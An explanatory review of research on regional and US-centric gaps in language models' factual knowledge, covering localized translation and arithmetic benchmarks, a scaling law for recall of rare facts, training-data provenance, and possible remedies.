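Another option is to write new questions. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Models ranked differently on MSQA than on SimpleQA. A version of Qwen 3.5 fell from second to eighth, while GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third. However, the questions aren't equally hard in every language. The Japanese ones, for example, include more about early history and belief systems.

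Rewriting an existing test avoids some of this problem. Each new item has the same structure as an old one, so researchers can compare a model's results on the two.

### Translation sentences with local names

In *CULTIVAR*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) rewrote part of FLORES+, a translation test that covers hundreds of languages and whose sentences were all originally written in English. They point out that a Hindi speaker in India would rarely need to translate a sentence about Stanford's medical school into English.

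Cultivar starts from 200 sentences with at least two named entities each, leaving out subjects such as medicine, where names are the same everywhere. GPT-5.5 received each English sentence with its translation and a location, and rewrote both with local people, places and organizations. It preserved the sentences' structure and kept them translations of each other. The dataset covers 27 combinations of language and place, such as German in Switzerland and Yoruba in Nigeria.

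For each combination, one annotator, who had to know both languages and have lived in the place, reviewed all the sentences. They could accept a rewrite, edit it or restore the original. On average, annotators accepted 70%, edited about 28% and restored under 2%, but the number accepted ranged from 1 of 200 for Hindi set in Germany to 193 for Filipino set in the Philippines. Because each combination had only one annotator, it's unclear how much of this range comes from the quality of the rewrites and how much from differences in the annotators' strictness.

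The instructions told annotators that rewrites "do not need to be factual (and many are not)". They only had to be plausible.

The researchers then had 32 open models translate both versions into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words or word parts match a reference translation, and chrF, which does the same with characters. Their main measure is the change in score:

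Δ = score on the localized sentences − score on the original sentences

Scores fell slightly on average, by 0.5 from about 37 for BLEU and by 1.1 from about 59 for chrF. The ranking of the models hardly changed. All eight models built for translation did worse on the local sentences. Of the 24 general-purpose models, 18 improved by BLEU but only three by chrF, so for most of them the direction of the change depends on the measure.

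### Memorized sentences or unfamiliar names

ByteDance's Seed-X and Cohere's Aya Expanse lost far more than the other models. They may have seen FLORES+ in training, or may be weak on local names. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by counting two kinds of words in the translations.

The first count covers words that the rewrite removed from the English reference but that still appear in the model's translation. If a sentence no longer mentions Stanford but the model still writes "Stanford", it is probably reproducing a memorized translation. The second count covers words that the rewrite added to the reference but that the translation lacks, which suggests the model has trouble with the local content. It is an upper limit on these errors, because a translator can often choose a different word that is also correct.

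| Model | Change in BLEU | Old words still present | New words missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-X 7B | −9.7 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | −8.9 | 1.0% | 21% |
| Hy-MT2 7B | −2.2 | 0.9% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.4 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Average of 32 models | −0.5 | 0.9% | 24% |

The old words rarely appeared in any model's translations, so the researchers found no direct evidence of word-for-word memorization. Weakness on local names doesn't explain the large losses either, since Seed-X missed no more of the new words than Hy-MT2 or Llama did.

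The researchers suspect a looser kind of overfitting, in which a model has learned the style and sentence structure of FLORES+ and so matches its reference translations unusually well. A manual check of Chinese sentences supports this. Seed-X made 61 errors and Qwen 3.5 9B made 54, yet Seed-X's BLEU scores were 5 to 9 points higher. For these two models, the drop probably reflects inflated scores on the original test more than gaps in knowledge of other regions.

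### One language set in several countries

A lower score on local sentences isn't necessarily a sign of regional bias, because rewriting can make a sentence harder or easier for other reasons. BLEU rose by 2.5 for Malagasy sentences set in Madagascar and fell by 2.0 for German sentences set in Switzerland. Comparing the same language in different settings removes some of these differences:

| Language and setting | Change in BLEU | Change in chrF |
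|---|---|---|
| Chinese, United States | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Chinese, United Kingdom | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Chinese, China | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Chinese, Singapore | −4.3 | −2.2 |
| Hindi, United States | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Hindi, India | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Hindi, Germany | −0.3 | −1.3 |

Models did best on American content in both languages, which Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues attribute to a US-centric bias in the training data. The advantage doesn't extend to the West in general, since models did worse on Hindi sentences about Germany than on those about India.

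The manual check gave more mixed results. Across ten models, a Chinese speaker found 277 errors in the sentences set in China, 279 in those set in the United Kingdom and 199 in those set in the United States. The sentences set in China had 78 more errors than the American ones, and 54 of these came from writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, which American names don't require. Other errors with named entities were almost equal, at 133 for China and 131 for the United States. The British sentences had 171, so the models seem to handle American names better than British ones.

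The American advantage also disappeared in the three largest models, all versions of Qwen 3.5. Together they made 27 errors on the Chinese setting and 31 on each of the other two.

### Arithmetic problems with local names and money

Changing the names in an arithmetic problem doesn't change the answer, so the two versions are easy to compare. Azime and colleagues built a system that does this automatically in 18 languages, most of them African. A language model finds the personal names, organizations and currencies in an English problem. The system replaces them with entries from lists that volunteers compiled, and a model then writes the new problem in the target language, using the existing translation as a guide. If the result fails a set of checks, the system keeps the unlocalized version.

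In one example, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% interest a month and repays him after three months. In the Swahili version, Camari owes Julani 100 shillings on the same terms. It is odd to charge interest on 100 shillings, which is less than a dollar, but the arithmetic still works.

Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was up to 9% lower on the localized problems than on the plain translations, and that most of the other models also did worse on the localized problems. The 9% is the largest drop among many languages, each with only 250 problems, so chance probably contributed to it. When the researchers put the African names and currencies into the English problems, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B did better than on the originals, so unfamiliar names can't be a general obstacle to the arithmetic.

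They also trained two small models on localized problems and concluded that this made the models more robust. When the training data combined all the versions, Llama 3 8B did better on local problems than on plain translations in 14 of 17 languages. But the amount of training data varies across the languages in that count. For Hausa, the model did better on the local version with 5,000 training examples and worse with the three other amounts tested.

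Newer models show a smaller effect. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 250 problems in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, first as plain translations and then with local names, places, currencies and numerals. Average accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.4%. The smallest model, Atlas-Chat 2B, fell from 25.1% to 19.9%, while GPT-5.4 rose from 89.1% to 89.7%.

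Some of the drop in accuracy may have little to do with culture, because most of the localized versions also replaced the digits 0–9 with the numerals common in much of the Arab world. Accuracy fell as much in Modern Standard Arabic as in any regional variety, even though the sample entry for Modern Standard Arabic changes only the person's name and the digits and keeps a French city and dollars.

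Individual answers can also change when the average doesn't. For three versions of Google's Gemma 4, 8.8% of the problem pairs had one right and one wrong answer. About 180 answers went from right to wrong, and about 136 from wrong to right. Some of these flips are random, since a model can answer the same problem differently on a second try. But in 13 of 18 combinations of model and language variety, localization caused more flips than repetition did.

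### What models change when they adapt a problem

In those tests, researchers prepared the local versions and models solved them. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, studied how models do the rewriting. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each adapted 60 English problems into seven languages, producing 1,260 versions. These were for pupils in India (Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi), Pakistan (Sindhi and Urdu) and Italy (Sicilian and Italian). The prompt asked the model to act as a schoolteacher in the pupils' country but didn't specify what to change.

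The researchers followed 309 items, such as names, foods and shops, through every version. This produced 6,489 records, including those for unchanged items. The percentages below don't add up to 100 because models also made some items vaguer, turned them into something else or dropped them.

| Item | Records | Replaced with a local equivalent | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal names | 1,176 | 96% | 4% |
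| Currency names | 105 | 94% | 0% |
| Foods | 126 | 87% | 8% |
| Sports and games | 84 | 42% | 46% |
| Units of measurement | 336 | 38% | 45% |
| Occupations | 210 | 30% | 52% |
| Life events, such as weddings | 105 | 4% | 93% |
| Roles, such as student | 105 | 1% | 99% |

Suchdev and Lovato argue that models change the surface details of a problem but leave deeper assumptions in place. Their main example is that "third-graders" stayed in every version, although Pakistani pupils are in "Class 3" and Italian pupils in "terza elementare". The Italian evidence is uncertain because neither coder knew the language. They had machine translations back into English, which could easily have turned "terza elementare" into "third grade" and made a local term look unchanged.

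The study gives no overall figure for how often changes were superficial, because the coders recorded what happened to each item but not whether the change was appropriate. It does count one clear error, in Bengali. The prompt specified students in India, but the models changed 77 of 101 currency items (76%) to the Bangladeshi taka. They defaulted to the country where most Bengali speakers live, not to the West. In Hindi, they always used the Indian rupee. One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", Bangladesh's national anthem, which is a less obvious mistake because Rabindranath Tagore wrote the song and it is well known in India too.

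The egg hunt in the paper's title comes from the Urdu and Sindhi versions, in which models turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-searching competition on Eid. They replaced the festival but kept an activity that isn't part of Eid. Models made the same kind of mistake in LOFTI when they gave an Indian institution a detail from the original American one.

All three models made the same type of change to an item in 62.5% of cases, but they also agreed on the wording of the result in only 33.5%. Such disagreement could be healthy variety, except that each model kept reusing the same few replacements. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy:

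H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each value, such as each name, within a category. Entropy is higher when there are more values and they are more evenly spread. Average entropy across categories fell in all 21 combinations of model and language. Entropy fell most for names, by 2.6 bits on average, equivalent to reducing the number of equally common names to about a sixth. A teacher who adapts one problem at a time wouldn't notice the loss of variety.

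### Plausible names and true facts

The three kinds of rewriting make different demands:

| Material | What the new version needs | What the tested model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem | A plausible name and currency, with the quantities unchanged | The number |
| Translation sentence | Matching names in two languages | The wording, including the names |
| Factual sentence | A true counterpart | The entity and every detail |

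Replacing only the name in "Stanford University opened in 1891" gives "The University of Delhi opened in 1891", which is false because that university dates from 1922. In a translation test, a model that accurately translates the false sentence from Hindi into English still gets full marks. In an arithmetic problem about the university's age in 1991, the answer is still 100. In localized rewriting, as in LOFTI, the model has to produce the new sentence itself, and it fails unless it changes the date.

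Translation tests and arithmetic problems can still draw on some local knowledge. A translator has to know the usual English spelling of a place name, and someone solving a problem with a local unit may need to know its size. But a model can do well on both kinds of test without knowing whether anything in the text is true. Using taka in the Bengali problems, for example, would not change any of the answers.

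Checking that a sentence is true also takes more work than checking that it sounds right for the place. A Cultivar annotator needed only 4 to 12 hours for 200 sentence pairs, because each pair just had to sound right. LOFTI's annotators had to establish what was true, and they covered only one country.

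## What the tests agree on, where they differ, and what causes the gaps

In most tests that include Western countries, models do better on questions about those countries, or at least about the United States, than on questions about other countries. Few of these tests use equally difficult questions for each country, so the direction of the gaps is more certain than their size.

| Test | Task | Places | Difficulty matched? | Among the newest models tested | Gap |
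|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOFTI | Rewriting a sentence | India, its states and its cities | No Western targets to match | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4's FC falls from 0.67 for India to 0.56 for cities |
| WorldBench | World Bank figures | About 200 countries | Same questions, not equally hard | Models from 2023 | Average error of 0.32 for North America, 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa |
| TiEBe | News events | 22 countries | No | Llama 4 Maverick | Up to 41 points behind the United States |
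| NaijaFacts | National statistics | Nigeria, Britain, United States | Nearly the same questions, different sources | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 | About 30 points in English |
| ListQA | Lists of facts | Countries grouped by continent | No | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Africa and Asia lowest, South America high |
| Twenty Questions | Identifying a famous person | 172 countries | Only by rank within each country | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13–21 points between North and South |
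| Coelho and colleagues' test | Judging news claims | Six regions | No | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14–19 points from memory, 2 or less with the right article |
| LocQA | Questions that name no country | 46 countries | Same questions | Grok 4 | American answers in 50% of responses, 26% expected |
| Cultivar | Translating sentences with local names | 27 pairs of language and place | Same sentence structure | Qwen 3.5 | 2.4 BLEU points between Chinese sentences set in the United States and in China |

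The tests report gaps in different units, so averaging them would be meaningless. Most of the tests show an American advantage and, where they cover Africa, low scores there. This pattern has persisted across several generations of models. NaijaFacts tested some of the newest models and still found one of the widest gaps.

Results for the rest of the West are less consistent. GPT-4 did better on China, India and Japan than on Spain and Germany in XNationQA, and models did worst on France among the five countries in the first version of TiEBe. Models did well on South America in ListQA, which covers well-known subjects and draws most of its South American questions from Brazil. But they did much worse on Brazil than on the United States in that early version of TiEBe, which covers daily news. LOFTI can't be used for any of these comparisons because all its targets are in India.

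In TiEBe, a country's wealth predicts how well models recall its news. In LocQA, the number of people in a country who speak the question's language predicts whether models assume by default that the question is about that country. These findings are compatible because only LocQA leaves the model to guess the country. Both could also result from the amount of text, since rich countries and large language communities each produce a lot of it.

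### A scaling law for recall

Kandpal and colleagues showed that models recall a fact better when more training documents contain it. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) later combined the amount of text and the size of the model in one formula.

One study asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 research topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Removing duplicates left 8,829 references. The checking service SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with scholarly databases, and an LLM judge decided whether the work was relevant. Multiplying the two results gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

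The formula comes from 16 models with known sizes, between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, the unit for which the coefficients give sensible scores. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a proxy for the unknown amount of training text. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its curve is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

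The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality. Size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds 18 points. Those shares depend on the models and topics in the sample, so they don't mean that size always matters more than the number of works.

In the middle of the curve, a straight line is a fair approximation. Along that line, a tenfold drop in the number of works lowers quality by about 0.08, and a tenfold increase in size raises it by 0.224 in Meta's Llama family. To offset a tenfold shortage of text, a Llama model therefore needs

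10^(0.08 / 0.224) ≈ 2.3

times as many parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters would have to grow to about 160 billion to do as well on a topic with 1,000 works as it did on one with 10,000. A hundredfold shortage would take about 5.2 times the parameters. The logistic formula, which covers four model families, gives a slightly smaller factor of 10^(0.46 / 1.48), or about 2.0, for each tenfold shortage.

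Models would have to be much larger to score well on the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, still some 20 times the size of DeepSeek's model.

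Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference between stored facts, which occurs because a model stores many more facts than it has independent directions in its internal activity. With N directions, the typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√N. The model recalls a fact when the fact's signal, which grows with its frequency in the training text, is stronger than the interference. More parameters reduce the interference, and more text strengthens the signal. They offer this as motivation for the formula, not proof, because their data can't test the individual assumptions.

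When the signal is too weak, models fall back on what is typical, as Mixtral did with its invented cartoonist. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

If the same curve held for countries, a shortage of text would cause a small gap in weak models, which know little about either country, and a larger one in models scoring near the middle of the scale, before shrinking again as models approached full marks. The gap could therefore widen for a while even as models improved on both countries.

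This may partly explain why the three strongest models in NaijaFacts had the widest gap between Nigeria and the other two countries. It can't be the whole reason, because the formula keeps the ratio between the two countries' odds constant, but that ratio was about 4 for the average scores of all eight models and roughly 5 to 10 for the strongest three.

### How far the law applies to countries

Smith and colleagues tested research topics, not countries, and all their topics and references were in English. A scholarly reference is also an unusual kind of fact, with a fixed format and many copies in other papers' bibliographies. The formula makes it plausible that scarce text causes much of the regional gap, but its coefficients may be quite different for an athlete's birthplace or an election's date.

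A topic with millions of works also has both more text about each important paper and more papers that would count as correct answers. A model asked for ten references on rural school dropout has far fewer correct answers to choose from. The number of works therefore doesn't separate the two effects, and LOFTI's city items have the same problem.

The checking could add to the effect. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings, and all its errors were real papers that it failed to confirm. If such papers are more common in obscure fields, the scores for those fields will be too low. (Smith is a co-founder of the service, but the other four authors carried out the comparison with human reviewers.)

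The formula leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. Smith and colleagues attribute that share to other differences between models, especially in training, so it isn't a measure of regional bias. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, although they are the same size and had the same topics.

### Where the training text comes from

Developers of the leading models don't publish their training text, so researchers study public collections. The most extensive audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), traced 3,717 text datasets to the organizations that made them. North American and European organizations accounted for 93% of the text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and African and South American organizations for less than 0.2%. The number of countries producing datasets had risen since 2013, but the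 geographic concentration of the data had not changed significantly.

These figures describe who assembled the datasets, not which places the text is about. If a Californian company packages Wikipedia articles about Kenya, the audit counts them as North American. The text datasets are also for post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, whereas models learn most of their facts earlier, in pretraining. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) suggests that South America's tiny share helps explain gaps like those in TiEBe. That share may reflect the same imbalance, but it doesn't measure how much text about Brazil a model has read.

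*AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets, separately records the countries a dataset represents and the countries that produced it. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of 30.9 billion pretraining documents from its web address. The amount of text per region varied by more than a hundredfold. They found 546 documents for Chichewa in Malawi.

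The method could assign a country to only 26% of the documents, because an address ending in .com or .org often doesn't indicate one. The unlabeled documents probably include much of the American web. The largest labeled group, with 1.33 billion documents, was English from the United Kingdom, where sites often use .uk. The labels are also uncertain, since even in the most reliable category they matched the country declared in the page's code only 41% of the time.

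Counts by language avoid the problem with addresses, though they can't separate countries that share a language. *FineWeb2* (2025), a pretraining collection, has 152 million documents in Polish and 100 million in Indonesian, but Indonesia has more than seven times Poland's population, so Polish has over ten times as many documents per inhabitant. Many Indonesians also write in other languages, such as Javanese, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

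Wealth seems to matter for images as well. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used captions to locate pictures of 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, in three large English collections. The United States, Britain and Canada supplied 48.0% of the pictures, Africa 3.8% and South America 1.8%. A country's share correlated with its GDP at 0.82. This link with GDP resembles the one in TiEBe, although language models don't get most of their facts from image captions.

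American conventions also dominate English text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as spellings ending in -ize and -ise. The American form was more common in all six pretraining collections and all 21 post-training datasets they examined. American spellings made up 73% in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books. Spelling is weak evidence about factual content, though, since an article in American English can be about Lagos.

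### Region or amount of text

If a model recalls Nigerian facts poorly only because its training data contains less about Nigeria, one could argue that it has no bias against Nigeria and would do just as badly on equally obscure facts about Ohio. The low scores on American counties in LocalBench support this view. So does the scaling law, under which false references are a predictable result of fitting unevenly documented knowledge into a model with limited capacity.

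The reply is that unequal documentation is itself the bias. Nayeem and Rafiei argue this about language. They use "structural bias" to mean an advantage that runs through several stages of development, and trace it to colonial history, the reach of American companies and decisions about data. Applied to facts, the argument is that a Nigerian user gets the wrong answer whatever the cause, and that the amount of text about Nigeria was never neutral.

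A language's share of the training text also depends partly on how much work developers put into collecting and filtering it. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini compared two common sets of rules for removing poor web pages and found that one discarded about 20% of their Portuguese documents and the other about 43%. They also point out that FineWeb2 doesn't score its non-English documents for educational value, although its English predecessor has such scores.

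The reply is convincing about how to define the bias, since the definition doesn't depend on the cause. But the cause matters for predicting the bias and fixing it. If the amount of text explains the whole gap, adding text should close it, and a famous Nigerian should be as easy to recall as an equally documented American. If region has an effect of its own, a gap would remain between subjects with the same amount of text.

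There is some evidence that regional gaps remain after accounting for popularity, but no study has measured them cleanly. Lalai and colleagues concluded that neither page views nor counts in a training corpus fully explained the gaps in Twenty Questions, but they didn't compare people of equal fame across regions. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, came closer by sampling 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models across levels of popularity and parts of the world. They examined how accuracy relates to both, but their regions are too broad to test for a Western advantage, since "the Americas" combines the United States with Bolivia. Africa had only 18 of the 1,000 disasters and none of the cars.

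Fame is also an imperfect measure of how much text there is about a particular fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models are much better at recognizing the names of more prominent entities, but only slightly better at recalling dates, such as when those entities were founded. Some subject areas are also easier or harder than prominence would predict. An Indian and an American company with equal page views could therefore differ greatly in how many documents give their founding years. A regional gap that remains after adjusting for page views may still come from a shortage of text about the fact being tested.

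Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, looked for other explanations. They collected English tweets from the areas around 927 airports, grouped them into samples with the same 250 keywords, and measured how predictable each sample was to six small models. Tweets from the United States and Britain were the most predictable, and those from India and Southeast Asia were among the least. Differences in population, GDP per person or air travel did not explain the pattern. For one of the models, tweets from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia were more predictable than those from Australia.

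This is evidence that wealth doesn't fully explain the gaps. It isn't evidence against the amount of text as a cause, because Dunn and colleagues couldn't measure that. A tweet can also be hard to predict because of its grammar or slang, so the results aren't a direct measure of factual knowledge.

There is strong evidence that the amount of training text is a major cause of the gaps, because accuracy fell when Kandpal and colleagues changed the training documents. Region may also have an effect of its own, but the comparisons that suggest this measure the amount of text poorly. Researchers could test for a regional effect by counting the documents behind each fact in an open training corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and comparing accuracy across countries on facts with equal counts.

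### What factual gaps do not show

A model that knows little about a country may or may not treat its people unfairly. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models*, a January 2026 study of regional preference, shows how much tests of knowledge differ from tests of unfair treatment. Each prompt contains two options linked to different places, usually with an instruction to answer in one word. In one example, the options are to interview a candidate from India or one from the United Kingdom, with no other information about either. The score is the share of prompts on which the model chooses an option, multiplied by ten.

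GPT-3.5 scored 9.5, GPT-4o 5.8, Mistral 7B 2.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5. A model that always picked India would get the same 10 as one that always picked Britain, so a high score isn't evidence of a preference for the West. It may mostly reflect obedience to the instruction to answer in one word. The ranking also doesn't follow general ability, since Mistral 7B is much smaller and weaker than GPT-4o but made far fewer unsupported choices.

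Requests for stories and travel advice often have no correct answer. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, asked five models for both, covering places in 190 countries. Travel advice for Sub-Saharan Africa was 37–43% less distinctive than advice for North America, measured by how rarely its words appeared in responses about other places. Hardship appeared in 47% of stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those set in North America.

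Bhagat and colleagues then compared these results with each country's GDP per person and with the number of times its name appears in the Pile, a public training corpus. These are the correlations for GPT-4:

| Feature of the output | GDP per person | Mentions in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of travel advice | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Distinctiveness of stories | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Place names in stories | 0.49 | 0.37 |
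| Hardship in stories | −0.54 | −0.20 |
| Sadness in stories | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Distinctive detail is tied slightly more closely to the amount of text about a country than to its wealth, as one would expect if it depends on knowledge. Hardship is tied much more closely to wealth. The models seem to have learned to associate poor countries with hardship, and having more text about a country does little to change that. Counting country names is a crude way to measure the amount of text, because it also picks up the US state of Georgia and people called Jordan or Chad.

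Hardship is more common in poor countries, so including it doesn't make these stories factually wrong. The possible harm is that nearly half the stories about a region have the same theme, which could happen even if the model recalled every fact correctly. Cheerful stories about Niger likewise wouldn't show that a model knew the country's population. Bhagat and colleagues didn't establish whether the places in the travel advice were relevant or correctly described, so their results can't show how often the advice was false.

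### Which remedy fits which fault

| Remedy | Fact missing from the model | Fact stored but not recalled | Western default |
|---|---|---|---|
| More local text in training | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Often | Unclear |
| Retrieval | Yes, if the search succeeds | Yes, if the search succeeds | Sometimes |
| Stating the location | No | Sometimes | Yes |

Of these, only more local text adds the missing facts to the model itself. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini continued training a small English model on a Portuguese collection of about 120 billion tokens. The model did better in Portuguese than it would have after more training in English. Some of that gain may come from better command of the language rather than more knowledge of Brazil.

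The scaling law also suggests that developers would need a lot of text, since a tenfold increase helps only about as much as doubling the model's size. Smith and colleagues expect the largest gains for subjects that a model can almost recall, and they recommend retrieval for the rarest ones. With only 546 documents in Chichewa from Malawi, developers can't collect ten times as many from the web. People would first have to write or digitize them.

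If a model has stored a fact but can't produce it, training it on more text may be unnecessary. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of such facts. It helped especially with rare facts and with questions that reverse the order in which the source mentions two things. In multiple-choice tests, models recognized the right answer to reversed questions as well as they did for ordinary ones. For LOFTI's cities, this suggests first searching for a list of local candidates and then having the model choose among them.

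Retrieval almost eliminated the regional gap in fact-checking when the model received the right article, but it failed when the source contained little relevant information. Retrieval therefore moves the problem from the model's training text to the search engine's index, which may favour the same countries.

Stating the user's location is the easiest remedy for a Western default, but it can't supply facts the model lacks. It also leads models to mention the country when nobody asked about it. Col and Chan found slightly fewer of these mentions for countries where more people enrol in higher education (r = −0.17). They suggest that the kind of knowledge a country produces may matter more than how many people are online. The correlation explains only about 3% of the variation between countries, so it supports that idea only weakly.

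Developers need better tests to tell which of these faults a model has. They need to ask each question with and without naming the country, and pair it with a question about an equally documented Western subject. Coverage is also uneven. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared their web documents with 277 cultural benchmarks and found that 21% of the combinations of region and cultural subject had text but no benchmark. The Caribbean had no benchmark for 11 of the 14 subjects. Their sorting of text into subjects was unreliable, with two human annotators agreeing only modestly, but a developer who wanted to test how well a model understands the Caribbean would still have few benchmarks to use.
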